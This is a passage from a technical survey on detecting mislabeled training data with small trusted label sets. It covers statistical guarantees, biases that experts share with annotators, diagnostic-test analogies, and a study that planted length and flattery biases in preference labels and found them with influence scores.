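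The conditions were demanding in experiments. The second condition was close to failing when 20–25% of labels were wrong in data from a power plant, and when only about 5% were wrong in data on song release years. In a simulation with 500 items, 90 features and 50 wrong labels, the method found exactly the mislabeled items once every error was larger than 2.9 without trusted items, or 2.4 with 100 of them. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so even with the trusted items, every error had to be at least 24 times that size.

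Zhang, Zhu and Loh also ask which training items an expert should verify if an adversary can place up to $t$ errors anywhere. For labels without noise, they give a sufficient condition for finding all the errors. For any alternative set of coefficients that agrees with the true set on every verified item, no $t$ items can account for half or more of the total disagreement between the two sets. This rules out the invisible label changes that an adversary could exploit. On a small dataset about concrete, items chosen by this rule worked better overall than random items or those with the most unusual inputs. But the search tried every possible combination of items, which is feasible only for small datasets.

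### Guarantees from random checks

Another kind of guarantee needs no assumption about how the errors arose, but it limits only the average error across the dataset. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) start with labels from an AI model, each with a score for how uncertain the model is. Experts check a random sample, which gives an upper limit on the errors that would remain if every label below a given uncertainty were accepted. The method uses this limit to choose a cut-off, and experts label everything above the cut-off. The share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is then at most $\varepsilon$, with a probability the user chooses.

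The model can be arbitrarily bad, but then experts have to label more. If the model is good, the random sample can be small. Suppose the target is an error rate below 5%, and 3% of the accepted labels in the sample are wrong. By the usual normal approximation, about 200 checks are enough for 95% confidence that the target is met. With 50 checks and the same 3%, the upper limit would be about 7%, above the target. Even if the target is met, the remaining errors could all be in one group.

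The random sample also has to represent the items it is used to judge. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) show in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* how this can fail when pathologists label cells one area at a time. The researchers divided an image of pancreas tissue with more than 100,000 cells into 206 areas. The mix of cell types changed irregularly from area to area, and so did the model's scores for cells of the same type. A cut-off based on the first areas would therefore be unreliable for later ones.

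CARED has an expert check a new random sample from every batch and uses the results to adjust how readily it accepts labels in later batches. This keeps the long-run error rate under control however the data change, and one version does so separately for each cell type, including rare ones. In tests with a target of 10%, the error rate stayed below the target, and up to 70% of cells needed no expert. But the expert checked a tenth of each batch, or about 10,000 cells for an image of about 100,000.

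Whether experts can save work by choosing what to check instead of sampling at random depends on the question, as Black and Ye (2025) show in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*. In their model, a share $\lambda$ of the data is relevant, and only a check can reveal whether an item is. Estimating a proportion among the relevant items to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2\lambda)$ checks, however an algorithm chooses them. If 1% of the data is relevant and the estimate may be off by ten percentage points, that is about 10,000 checks, ignoring constant factors.

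Choosing which items to check helps when testing whether the relevant items are spread evenly over a million categories. The obvious approach takes about ten million checks, while Black and Ye's takes about 10,000 but also needs about ten billion unchecked items. Choosing does not help with measuring an error rate inside a group that only an expert can recognise, because an error rate is a proportion.

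### Whether real data meet the assumptions

In the basic semi-verified model, the genuine points are a random sample of the whole distribution, so any sizeable region should contain some. Annotators who mislabel an entire region break this assumption. Charikar and colleagues note that their bounds for estimating a mean still hold if an adversary chooses which points to corrupt, though the error can be up to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ times as large. But those bounds are for the mean of all the data, which a small region barely affects.

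The crowd results hold only if good labellers are accurate on every kind of item. Suppose 70 of the 100 labellers in the earlier example, including the 40 best, give the same wrong label to one kind of item. More than 60 agree, so the method accepts the label without asking the expert. Meister and Valiant also assume that a good reviewer's mistakes are independent of one another. Real mistakes often aren't independent, because people tend to mislabel the same ambiguous items, as Mai and colleagues found with photographs.

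Developers have more control over where the trusted items come from. If they draw the items at random from the training set, the sample represents that set by design. But they may be tempted to verify items that experts find easy to judge, and the guarantee then covers only items like those. If the trained model will be used on different data, even a random sample of the training set comes from the wrong distribution.

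The choice of trusted labellers matters just as much when labels are opinions. In Meister and Valiant's main example, a company has product ratings from a mixed group of customers and wants to know what full-time students think. It pays a few students to rate randomly chosen products, and the algorithm uses these ratings to recover students' opinions from the old ones. If the company asked its own staff instead, the same algorithm would recover the opinions of customers who think like its staff, provided there were enough of them.

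All of these results also treat the trusted labels as correct, apart from random noise in the regression model. In the example with 100 labellers, one wrong answer from the expert would remove all 40 perfect labellers and keep only people who had made the same mistake. When the items are all true or all false, one wrong trusted label makes every label wrong. The guarantee from Candès and colleagues limits disagreement with the experts, so if the experts are wrong on 4% of items, a dataset that meets a 5% target could have up to 9% wrong labels.

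Choosing from a list is less fragile if the experts' mistakes are random and the learner picks the candidate with the fewest disagreements. If 5% of the trusted labels are randomly wrong, the correct candidate disagrees with about 5% of them, while a candidate that is wrong on a fifth of all items disagrees with about 23%. A moderate number of trusted items can still distinguish the two. But if the experts make the same mistakes as one of the wrong candidates, that candidate fits their labels best, and adding more of their labels only makes the learner more likely to choose it.

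## Biases that trusted labellers share with the main annotators

Comparing trusted labels with training labels can reveal a mistake only if one group of labellers makes it and the other does not. When labels are numbers, subtraction shows why. Write the main annotators' label for an item as

$$y = t + b + e$$

where $t$ is the correct label, $b$ is a bias that the trusted labellers share, and $e$ is the main annotators' own error. The trusted label for the same item is $\tilde y = t + b + \tilde e$, with a separate error $\tilde e$. The difference is

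$$y - \tilde y = e - \tilde e$$

and the shared bias has cancelled. For example, suppose an essay deserves 60 points and both groups add 8 because it is long. If their own errors are +2 and −1, the labels are 70 and 67. The difference of 3 contains nothing of the 8.

DUTI and influence scores compare the trusted labels with a model's predictions, but they also miss the shared bias $b$. A model trained on thousands of essays averages out most of the individual errors and learns to predict $t + b$, which differs from the trusted label only by $\tilde e$. If the trusted labellers add 4 points for length and the main annotators add 8, the 4-point difference is still visible.

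In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labelling error into a part that comes from the item, a part that comes from an annotator's lasting habits, and a part that comes from passing circumstances such as tiredness. They illustrate the first part with two annotators who make the same mistake on an ambiguous claim. Asking more people averages out the other two parts, but not this one.

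### Yes-or-no labels

In classification, the strength of the signal depends on how often each side makes the mistake. Take one kind of wrong answer, such as a fluent explanation with a false step, that labellers should always reject. The model has learned from the training labels to accept such answers with probability $p$, and the trusted labellers accept them with frequency $s$. The average trusted loss on these answers is

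$$L = -s\ln p - (1-s)\ln(1-p)$$

A classifier usually adjusts $p$ through the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, for which $dp/dz = p(1-p)$. The derivative of the loss is therefore

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -s(1-p) + (1-s)\,p = p - s$$

The trusted loss pushes the model to accept fewer of these answers, with a strength proportional to $p - s$. If every trusted label were correct, $s$ would be zero and the strength would be proportional to $p$.

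To turn this into influence scores, suppose that $z$ is the only parameter the model uses for these answers. Koh and Liang's formula then gives a training item a score of $(p-s)/p$ if its label is the wrong "accept", and $-(p-s)/(1-p)$ if its label is the correct "reject". A positive score makes a label suspect. With $p = 0.9$, the results are:

| Trusted labellers accept ($s$) | Push ($p - s$) | Score of a wrong "accept" | Score of a correct "reject" | Labels that look suspect |
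|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | −8.0 | the wrong ones |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.33 | −3.0 | the wrong ones, less clearly |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.5 | the correct ones |

In the second row, the trusted labellers get these answers wrong more often than right, but they still make the mistake less often than the model, so the scores correctly mark the wrong labels as more suspect. In the third row, they make it exactly as often as the model, and the scores no longer separate wrong labels from correct ones. In the last row, they make it more often than the model, and the few correct rejections in the training set look like the errors. Removing them would make the model accept even more wrong answers. Detection also reversed when Min and colleagues used a trusted set of long answers, as the next section describes.

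The same reversal can happen to DUTI's flags. In the ten-group example, the main annotators had wrongly marked 95 of the 100 items "no" in each of groups 5 and 10. If the trusted labellers had also marked their ten items in group 5 "no", the model would have passed the check in every group. The closest self-consistent labelling would then change only the five remaining "yes" labels in each of the two groups. DUTI would therefore flag ten correct labels and miss all 190 wrong ones.

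### Random mistakes in the trusted set

Random mistakes by the trusted labellers do less harm. If they mislabel 10% of items regardless of the input, they accept 10% of the answers they should reject, and the push falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

The slips also weakly push the model in the wrong direction where it is already right. If the model accepts a certain kind of good answer with probability 0.99 and careless trusted labellers accept only 90% of such answers, the trusted loss pushes the model to accept slightly fewer. This can hide a few scattered wrong rejections among the good answers. But the push is only 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, so a consistent mistake elsewhere still produces a much stronger one.

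More trusted items reduce the effect of chance. With $m$ trusted answers of one kind, the observed acceptance rate varies around $s$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/m}$. At $s = 0.1$, 25 answers give a push of about 0.80, with a standard error of 0.06. At $s = 0.6$, the push is 0.3, and about 11 answers are enough to make it twice its standard error. At $s = 0.9$, the push is zero on average, and more labels from the same people only make the estimate of zero more precise.

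### Where shared mistakes come from

Trusted labellers who use the same instructions as the main annotators can make the same mistakes, even if the two groups work independently, because any gap in the instructions affects both. For example, the document categories in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* had unclear boundaries, and experts who received only the same list of categories would also have had to guess where those boundaries were.

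Instructions can also be out of date. In *AUTONLU*, Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues (2021) describe a system for finding and fixing errors in the models behind a virtual assistant. They found that wrong labels were a surprisingly common cause of apparent model errors, and that the "golden" labels used for checking were sometimes wrong. Developers often changed the set of possible labels faster than anyone updated the guidelines. The golden labels also covered harder requests than the training labels did. Outside contractors often supplied the golden labels, and they probably knew less about the task than the linguists who directed the work on the training data.

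Missing evidence has the same effect as missing instructions. In the handwriting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, only the training labels came from blurred images. If the neural network had also labelled blurred versions of the trusted digits, many of its mistakes would have appeared in both sets. Checking each label twice from the same blurred image would not have helped.

Some inputs mislead almost everyone. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (Chu, Ma and Wang, 2021) gives the example of a small bird surrounded by sky, which annotators mistake for an aeroplane. An expert who glances at the picture may do the same. Training can also lead experts and annotators to make the same mistake, for example when they have learned the same rule of thumb and apply it where it fails.

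The procedure for verifying labels can also copy mistakes into the trusted set. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, asked crowdworkers to check links between names in a text and Wikipedia pages. Human annotators had made some of the links and two models had made the others. The workers accepted nearly all of them, even though the models' links often differed from the human ones. Ding and colleagues argue that many of the differing links were close enough to be acceptable. They also describe the default effect, people's tendency to accept an option already in front of them. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations. An expert who checks an existing training label may therefore accept an error they would have avoided when labelling from scratch.

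### What agreement can and cannot show

If the trusted labellers and the main annotators give the same yes-or-no label to 95% of items, exactly one group is wrong on each of the other 5%. On each item where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, and the labels do not show which. High agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the two groups would rarely make the same mistake, which cannot be assumed when they may share biases.

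Suppose that 10% of training labels and 5% of trusted labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, the two sets disagree on $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 14\%$ of items, which is more than the true training error rate. If every trusted error is also a training error, they disagree on only 5%, which is half the true rate. Lower disagreement can therefore result from either better labels or more shared errors.

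Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. The study behind the emergency authorisation of BinaxNOW, a rapid test for COVID-19, compared it with PCR, a slower laboratory test. In the final results, the rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR detected. But PCR misses some infections too. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) calculates that if PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

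The rapid test found 84.6% of the infections that PCR found, and 84.6% of 90% is about 76.1% of all infections, which gives the upper figure of 23.9% missed. The lower figure assumes that as many as possible of the people with a positive rapid test and a negative PCR test were infected.

Obradović also defines precisely how two tests might share errors. If they have a "tendency to wrongly agree", then whenever the reference test is wrong about people with a given health status, the new test is more likely than not to make the same error. This is plausible if both use the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab. The data cannot confirm it directly because they don't show who was infected. Even the range of 20% to 23.9% depends on knowing roughly how often PCR is wrong. A developer would have to get a similar figure for the trusted labellers from some other source.

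### Estimating errors when no test is perfect

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the errors of two imperfect tests without knowing anyone's true condition. Researchers give both tests to people from two populations with different rates of the disease. There are six unknowns: a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test, and the share of people with the disease in each population. The results in each population fall into four cells (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement). Because the four shares must add up to one, each population supplies three independent numbers. The two populations together give six equations, which researchers can solve for the six unknowns.

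The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that the two tests err independently among people with the same true condition. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used the Mantoux and Tine tests for tuberculosis, both skin tests on the arm. The method estimated six unknowns from six numbers, so no data remained to test the independence assumption.

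Hui and Walter had some outside evidence from an earlier study, which had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of these patients, close to Hui and Walter's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. Because all 362 patients had the disease, the comparison could not check the false-positive rates.

A small example shows how the method can fail on labels. Suppose that half of the answers in one batch are acceptable, and 80% in another. Trusted labellers and main annotators both mistake the same fifth of the unacceptable answers for acceptable ones. Apart from that, each group slips at random on 5% of items. The Hui–Walter calculation fits the resulting labels perfectly, with these estimates:

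| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acceptable answers in the first batch | 60% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers in the second batch | 84% | 80% |
| Unacceptable answers that each group accepts | 5% | 23% |
| Acceptable answers that each group rejects | 5% | 5% |

The calculation recovers the random slips exactly and counts the shared mistake as part of the truth.

More than two tests provide enough data to check how well a model fits, but the check can be misleading. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of test accuracy, sample size and other settings. A model that wrongly assumed the tests' errors were independent overestimated, by a median of 9.4 percentage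 points, the share of patients that the two dependent tests detected. It also underestimated how well the other two tests recognised healthy people.

The best of the usual checks detected a problem in 74.3% of datasets, but it flagged the dependent pair in only 12.1% and the independent pair in 64.9%. Okkaoglu and colleagues explain that the model tends to fit the pair of tests that agree most often, which is usually the pair with shared errors, and the misfit then appears elsewhere. Larger samples reduced the uncertainty around the estimates without correcting them. With 5,000 patients, the model's 95% intervals for the dependent tests contained the true detection rate only about 5% of the time.

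If trusted labellers and main annotators share a bias, they will tend to agree with each other, and an independent third source of labels added as a tie-breaker may look like the unreliable one. But in a favourable simulated case, where the two independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent pair, the check could identify the right pair every time and the estimates were unbiased. So independent evidence can expose a shared bias if there is enough of it and it is accurate enough.

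The model can allow for dependence between errors. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend this even when researchers are unsure whether tests share errors, because the more general model lost little precision in their simulations. They explain that tests may err together because they rely on the same biological mechanism or because mild cases are hard for every test to detect. Difficult training items probably make labellers err together in the same way that mild cases do for tests.

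Their simulations also show that treating an imperfect reference as perfect makes other tests look less accurate than they are. The reference test detected only about 65% of infections. When the analysis took its results as the truth, people whose infections it missed were counted as healthy, and other tests that correctly detected those infections were counted as wrong. In the same way, mistakes in a trusted set cause correct training labels to be counted as errors. Walter and Irwig point out that the tempting assumption that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always accurate biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

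### Errors in gold labels

Researchers usually treat the labels of a well-known test set, or those of experts, as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers judged each flagged item, or only a sample of the flagged items in the largest datasets. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels in these sets are wrong, including 2,916 (about 6%) in the part of the ImageNet photograph collection used for testing. The true rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed the labels that the algorithm did not flag. Even corrections that all five crowdworkers agreed on were sometimes wrong.

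They also tested 34 trained models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels the crowdworkers had corrected. The models that predicted the most of the original, wrong labels predicted the fewest of the corrected ones. One likely reason is that the training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the test labels, so a model that learns those mistakes scores higher on the original test labels by repeating them. Anyone who used the original test labels as a trusted set would reward the same errors.

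Text datasets have similar problems. In their review *Annotation Error Detection*, Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) report that earlier studies found about 2% of labels wrong in several well-known datasets, and sometimes more than 5%. One of these is CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles in which experts marked the names of people, places and organisations. In *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) compared several sets of labels for 400 of these articles with a carefully corrected version. They measured noise as 100 minus the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Noise was 5.5% in the original expert labels and 36.6% in labels chosen by a majority vote of crowdworkers.

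Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated the best possible result from the crowd by using the correct label whenever at least one worker had given it. The noise level was still 15.3%, and most of the remaining errors were names that no worker had marked. No method of choosing among the workers' answers could have recovered the correct labels for these errors. Some articles may have been labelled by few workers, though, so not every such error is a sign of shared bias.

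The expert errors also did more harm than a similar amount of artificial noise. A model reached an F1 score of 94.0 when trained on the corrected labels, 93.7 when Merdjanovska and colleagues planted artificial errors, and 89.8 when trained on the expert labels. The model learned the experts' errors but mostly not the artificial ones. Much of the evidence for methods that use trusted sets comes from tests with planted errors, which may therefore make detection look easier than it is.

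Chu and colleagues measured how many annotators made the same mistakes. In a set of labelled photographs, 61.0% of annotators mistook a street for "inside city", and 44.1% mistook open country for forest. In a set of music clips, 63.6% labelled metal as rock. These figures count everyone who made each mistake, however often they made it, but the mistakes are still far too common to be peculiar to individual annotators.

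Their method attributes each label either to a pattern of confusion that all annotators share or to one specific to a single annotator. It requires a record of who gave each label, and it can separate the two patterns only if they differ. If everyone always called metal "rock", the labels would contain nothing to distinguish metal from rock.

*Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (Herde, Huseljic and Sick, 2023) gives an example of how such a shared mistake can defeat a majority vote. Eight annotators label a photograph of a jaguar, and most choose "leopard", outvoting the few who label it correctly. The paper's method gives more weight to annotators whose labels are less correlated with everyone else's. This can protect a knowledgeable minority, as long as the minority labelled enough items to separate the classes.

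Recent audits that use language models to find label errors can miss errors that the models share with the original annotators. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used several models to re-label 160 items from each of four text datasets. Two experts then examined every item on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. They found that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. The study accepted the original label as correct whenever the models agreed with it, which left about 61% of the items in a dataset of summaries without an expert check. If the models and the original annotators had both been wrong about 5% of those items, the measured error rate of 16.9% would have been about three percentage points too low.

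### The loan and income experiments

Shared errors also affect how to interpret DUTI's results on real data. In the loan test, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on older applicants and used it both to produce the trusted labels and to determine which training labels were wrong.

If the classifier was wrong about some kind of applicant, the trusted labels repeated the mistake, and DUTI got credit under the answer key for changing correct labels to wrong ones that matched it. For example, if lenders had treated everyone from one district unfairly, regardless of age, the classifier could have learned to do the same. The term $b$ in the earlier equation would then have been in both the trusted labels and the answer key, and no precision or recall score could have revealed it.

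Many of the 96 labels counted as errors may also have nothing to do with age. Half of the 340 training applicants were over 25, and the suspected bias did not affect them. No classifier predicts every case correctly, and if this one disagreed with a quarter of the labels for those applicants, they would account for about 42 of the 96.

The income experiment followed the same steps, with a classifier trained on 2,000 men. The meaning of an "error" is even less clear here, because the label records whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Suppose that a woman earns $40,000 and the classifier predicts that a man with the same education and job would earn more than $50,000. Her label counts as an error, although it is accurate. Discrimination may well explain the gap, but relabelling her as a high earner would make the record false. Relabelling would be reasonable only if the model were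 meant to predict what people would earn under equal treatment, and the classifier's estimate of that is open to question.

The experiments are still a useful comparison of algorithms. DUTI and the other methods received the same trusted labels, and DUTI came closest to recovering the classifier's rule. The experiments are much weaker evidence that DUTI can find unfair decisions, because that would require labels from a source other than past decisions about the favoured group. The handwriting test is more convincing in this respect, since the digits' original labels did not depend on the network that made the errors.

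### The cost of independent labels

One response is for developers to choose trusted labellers who are unlikely to share the annotators' mistakes. The $p - s$ result supports this, because the trusted labellers only need to make the mistake clearly less often than the model does. Developers can arrange this in several ways, each with drawbacks.

The easiest remedy is to hide the existing label, as Nahum and colleagues did, so that experts cannot just accept it. This slows labelling and doesn't prevent mistakes that experts would make anyway. New instructions can fill a gap in the old ones, but then some disagreements will reflect a change in definition. If the new guidelines count a fax cover sheet as a letter and the old ones did not, the method will flag every fax cover sheet in the training set. A trusted set cannot determine which definition the model should follow, so somebody has to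 decide.

Using different evidence from the main annotators is closer to what Hui and Walter had in mind with an X-ray and a blood test, but that evidence is often expensive or slow to get. Obradović notes that a common reference test for Alzheimer's disease is an examination of the brain after death, which helps evaluate other tests but comes too late for the patient. In other fields, an expert might have to repeat an experiment or interview a witness instead of reading a report, so a budget for 300 trusted items might pay for only 20.

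Later outcomes, such as whether a customer repays a loan, can be independent of everyone's judgement. But a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and those are the cases where a biased rejection would matter most. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them. The evidence also arrives years after the decision, when the mix of applicants may have changed.

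Outcomes are also noisy, since a careful borrower can lose a job. Suppose a shared mistake has made 20% of the labels in some region wrong. If the independent evidence is wrong 2% of the time, it disagrees with about 21% of the labels in that region and 2% elsewhere. By the earlier approximation for comparing two rates, about 9 items from the region are enough to detect the difference. If outcomes are misleading 20% of the time, the disagreement rates are 32% in the region and 20% elsewhere, and detecting the difference takes about 77 items. Unlike a shared bias, this noise averages out, but the trusted set has to be several times larger.

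One compromise is to keep the ordinary trusted set and collect expensive independent evidence only for a small random sample of the items on which trusted labellers and main annotators agree. Most audits examine only the disagreements, so they cannot find mistakes that both groups share. If 60 agreed labels all pass the independent check, the rate of shared errors among agreed labels could still be as high as about 5%, and the sample could easily miss a mistake confined to a small region of the data.

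## What one study of preference labels caught and missed

A study of preference labels by Min and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of trusted items. It varies the number of items, their source and the kind of answer labelled as better. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers use such labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If the labellers favoured long or flattering answers, the chatbot learns to write them.

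### The planted biases

Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two replies in a conversation. To imitate labellers who favour longer replies, they selected a fifth of the pairs and flipped the label wherever people had chosen the shorter reply. This changed 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total.

For flattery, Min and colleagues used 15,000 pairs from another part of the dataset. Two language models rated how flattering each answer was, from 1 to 5. The researchers flipped the label when the preferred answer was less flattering by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of labels (about 626). The models' ratings were rough, with a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, though two human raters reached only 0.62 with each other.

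In both tests, the reward model was a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Its loss on a pair is $-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$, where $r$ is the model's score for an answer and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability.

The trusted sets came from held-out pairs in the same dataset. For length, Min and colleagues used the 2,629 pairs in which labellers had preferred the shorter answer. For flattery, they used 171 pairs in which labellers had preferred the less flattering one. Nobody rechecked these labels, so they are trusted only in the sense that a labeller who chose the shorter answer did not choose it for being longer.

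Each training pair then received an influence score based on the average trusted loss. To make this affordable, Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which hardly changed the results. They compared the scores with four simpler detectors:

| Detector | AUC for length | AUC for flattery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
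| Entropy of its prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to the nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Distance to the trusted set as a whole | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The influence score also caught more planted errors than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024, at the same rate of false alarms. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples instead of three did not improve its results. Newer models might do better.

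### Changing the trusted set

The number of trusted pairs mattered little. Over five random draws at each size, AUC stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for flattery. A small sample was enough to show the direction of the bias because the planted errors were all of one kind and spread across the data.

The source of the trusted pairs mattered more than their number. Min and colleagues replaced the trusted set for length with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, again keeping only pairs in which the better answer was shorter. AUC fell to 0.620, barely above the 0.616 that the reward model's confidence gives without any trusted set. Fifty pairs from the original dataset had been enough, so the set's size cannot explain the drop. HelpSteer2 contains messier prompts from real users and answers from a newer model, and the reward model probably treated its pairs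 as only loosely related to the training pairs.

The largest change came from using the 3,492 held-out pairs in which labellers had preferred the longer answer. AUC fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing. A simplified reward model shows why. Suppose that its score depends only on length, with weight $w$, and let $d$ be the length of the preferred answer minus the length of the other. The loss on a pair changes with $w$ at the rate

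$$\frac{d\ell}{dw} = -\bigl(1-\sigma(wd)\bigr)\,d$$

A pair in which the longer answer won has a positive $d$ and pulls $w$ up, while a pair in which the shorter answer won pulls $w$ down. A training label gets a positive influence score, which marks it as suspect, when its pair pulls $w$ in the opposite direction from the trusted set. If every trusted pair favours the shorter answer, the training labels that favour longer answers look suspect, including all 984 planted errors. If every trusted pair favours the longer answer, those errors look helpful and the correct preferences for short answers look suspect.

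Reversing the second ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, almost the same as the result with short answers. The two trusted sets therefore contained much the same information about length, but with opposite signs. The trusted labels in the second set favoured long answers more often than the model did, so $p - s$, as defined in the previous section, was negative. This can happen even when every trusted label is correct, because a longer answer is often the better one, and a set made up only of such cases still misleads the detector.

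Detection was worse with all 6,121 held-out pairs than with the short-answer set, but still better than chance. A developer who knew nothing about the bias would probably start with a mixed set like this. The best results came from sets that Min and colleagues had built to target a bias they had planted, and they acknowledge that someone has to curate such sets by hand.

Knowing the bias is useful even without influence scores. A rule that flags every pair whose preferred answer is longer would catch all the planted length errors, but it would also flag most of the other labels. Labellers preferred the longer answer in 57% of the held-out pairs, while the number of flips implies about 67% in the training pairs. The rule's AUC would be about 0.70 if the first figure is right and 0.64 if the second is. Either is better than all four simpler detectors in the table, none of which used the fact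 that the bias concerned length. The influence score's contribution is the improvement from 0.70 or 0.64 to 0.80.

### How many flags are right

An AUC of 0.8 does not tell an expert how many flagged labels will turn out to be wrong. That also depends on how common errors are. If a share $\pi$ of labels are wrong, and a detector catches a share $r$ of them while flagging a share $f$ of the correct labels, then

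$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Min and colleagues report that, at 80% recall, the length detector leaves 66.4% of correct labels unflagged and the flattery detector 48.9%. From these figures:

| | Length | Flattery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted errors | 984 | 626 |
| Planted errors caught | 787 | 500 |
| Other labels flagged | 4,709 | 7,345 |
| Share of all labels flagged | 37% | 52% |
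| Precision | 14% | 6% |

An expert looking for the length errors would have to read about 5,500 flagged pairs, and roughly one in seven would be a planted error. For flattery, it would be one in sixteen. The flags are still useful, since finding 80% of the errors by random checking would mean reading 12,000 pairs, but they leave the expert with many correct labels to check. If only 1% of labels were wrong and the detector worked equally well, about one flag in 43 would be right.

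These figures count every unplanted label as correct, which understates the detector's accuracy. Human checkers later judged 13% of a random sample of the original labels to be wrong. If that rate also applies to the unplanted labels that the detector flagged, about 600 of them were real errors. At the same rate, about an eighth of the planted flips would have replaced a wrong label with a right one. With both corrections, nearly one in four flagged labels would be wrong.

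### Correcting the flagged labels

Min and colleagues also flipped the labels with the highest scores and retrained the reward model. They set the number of flips to 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the number of planted errors. The last column below combines their two results, weighted by the number of pairs in each group.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy where the shorter answer won | Accuracy where the longer answer won | All pairs |
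|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original dataset, no planted errors | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on pairs where the shorter answer had won and fell by 7 on pairs where the longer one had. Min and colleagues describe the loss as relatively small, but there are more pairs of the second kind, so overall accuracy rose by only about two points. Both before and after the labels were corrected, it was below the 50% that guessing would give. The corrections clearly shifted the model towards shorter answers, but the table is weak evidence that they made it better at picking the better answer.

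The first column of results shows accuracy on the same trusted set that was used to choose which labels to flip, so it would tend to rise whether or not the flips were right. In the last round, Min and colleagues flipped 1,476 labels but had planted only 984 errors, so at least 492 of the flips changed labels they had not altered. They suggest that these flips removed length bias already in the dataset. The flips may also have biased the model towards short answers, which would fit its falling accuracy on long ones too.

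The flattery results look better. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where the less flattering answer had won and fell from 74% to 68% on the others, so overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 70%. But the test set had only 321 pairs, and the 171 in the first group had again served as the trusted set.

Flipping labels without checking them becomes riskier further down the ranking. At 80% recall, flipping every flagged label would correct 787 planted errors but also reverse 4,709 other labels. Deleting the flagged pairs would reduce the share of planted errors from 6.6% to about 2%, but would also remove more than a third of the data.

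Tests on real preference data also favour deletion over flipping. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. One method has six reward models vote on each pair and marks the label as unreliable if most of them prefer the rejected answer. On a dataset about safety, deleting the marked pairs raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.3 to 8.5, while flipping their labels lowered it to 3.2. Deletion won most of the comparisons. When Yeh and Li read some of the marked pairs from another dataset, they found that some labels were correct and that many prompts were too vague to produce a good answer, a problem that flipping the label cannot fix.

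### Flags in the unaltered labels

Min and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the original labels, with no planted errors. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 pairs with the highest influence scores and 100 random pairs. They did not see the original labels, and they could declare a tie.

| Pairs checked | Label judged wrong | Label judged right | Tie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
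| Length: top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flattery: top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Flattery: random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The length flags were wrong labels more than three times as often as random items were, so the method does find real errors. The random sample also makes it possible to estimate how many it left behind. If 13% of all 15,000 labels are wrong, there are about 1,950 errors, and the top 100 contain

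$$\frac{47}{0.13 \times 15{,}000} \approx 2.4\%$$

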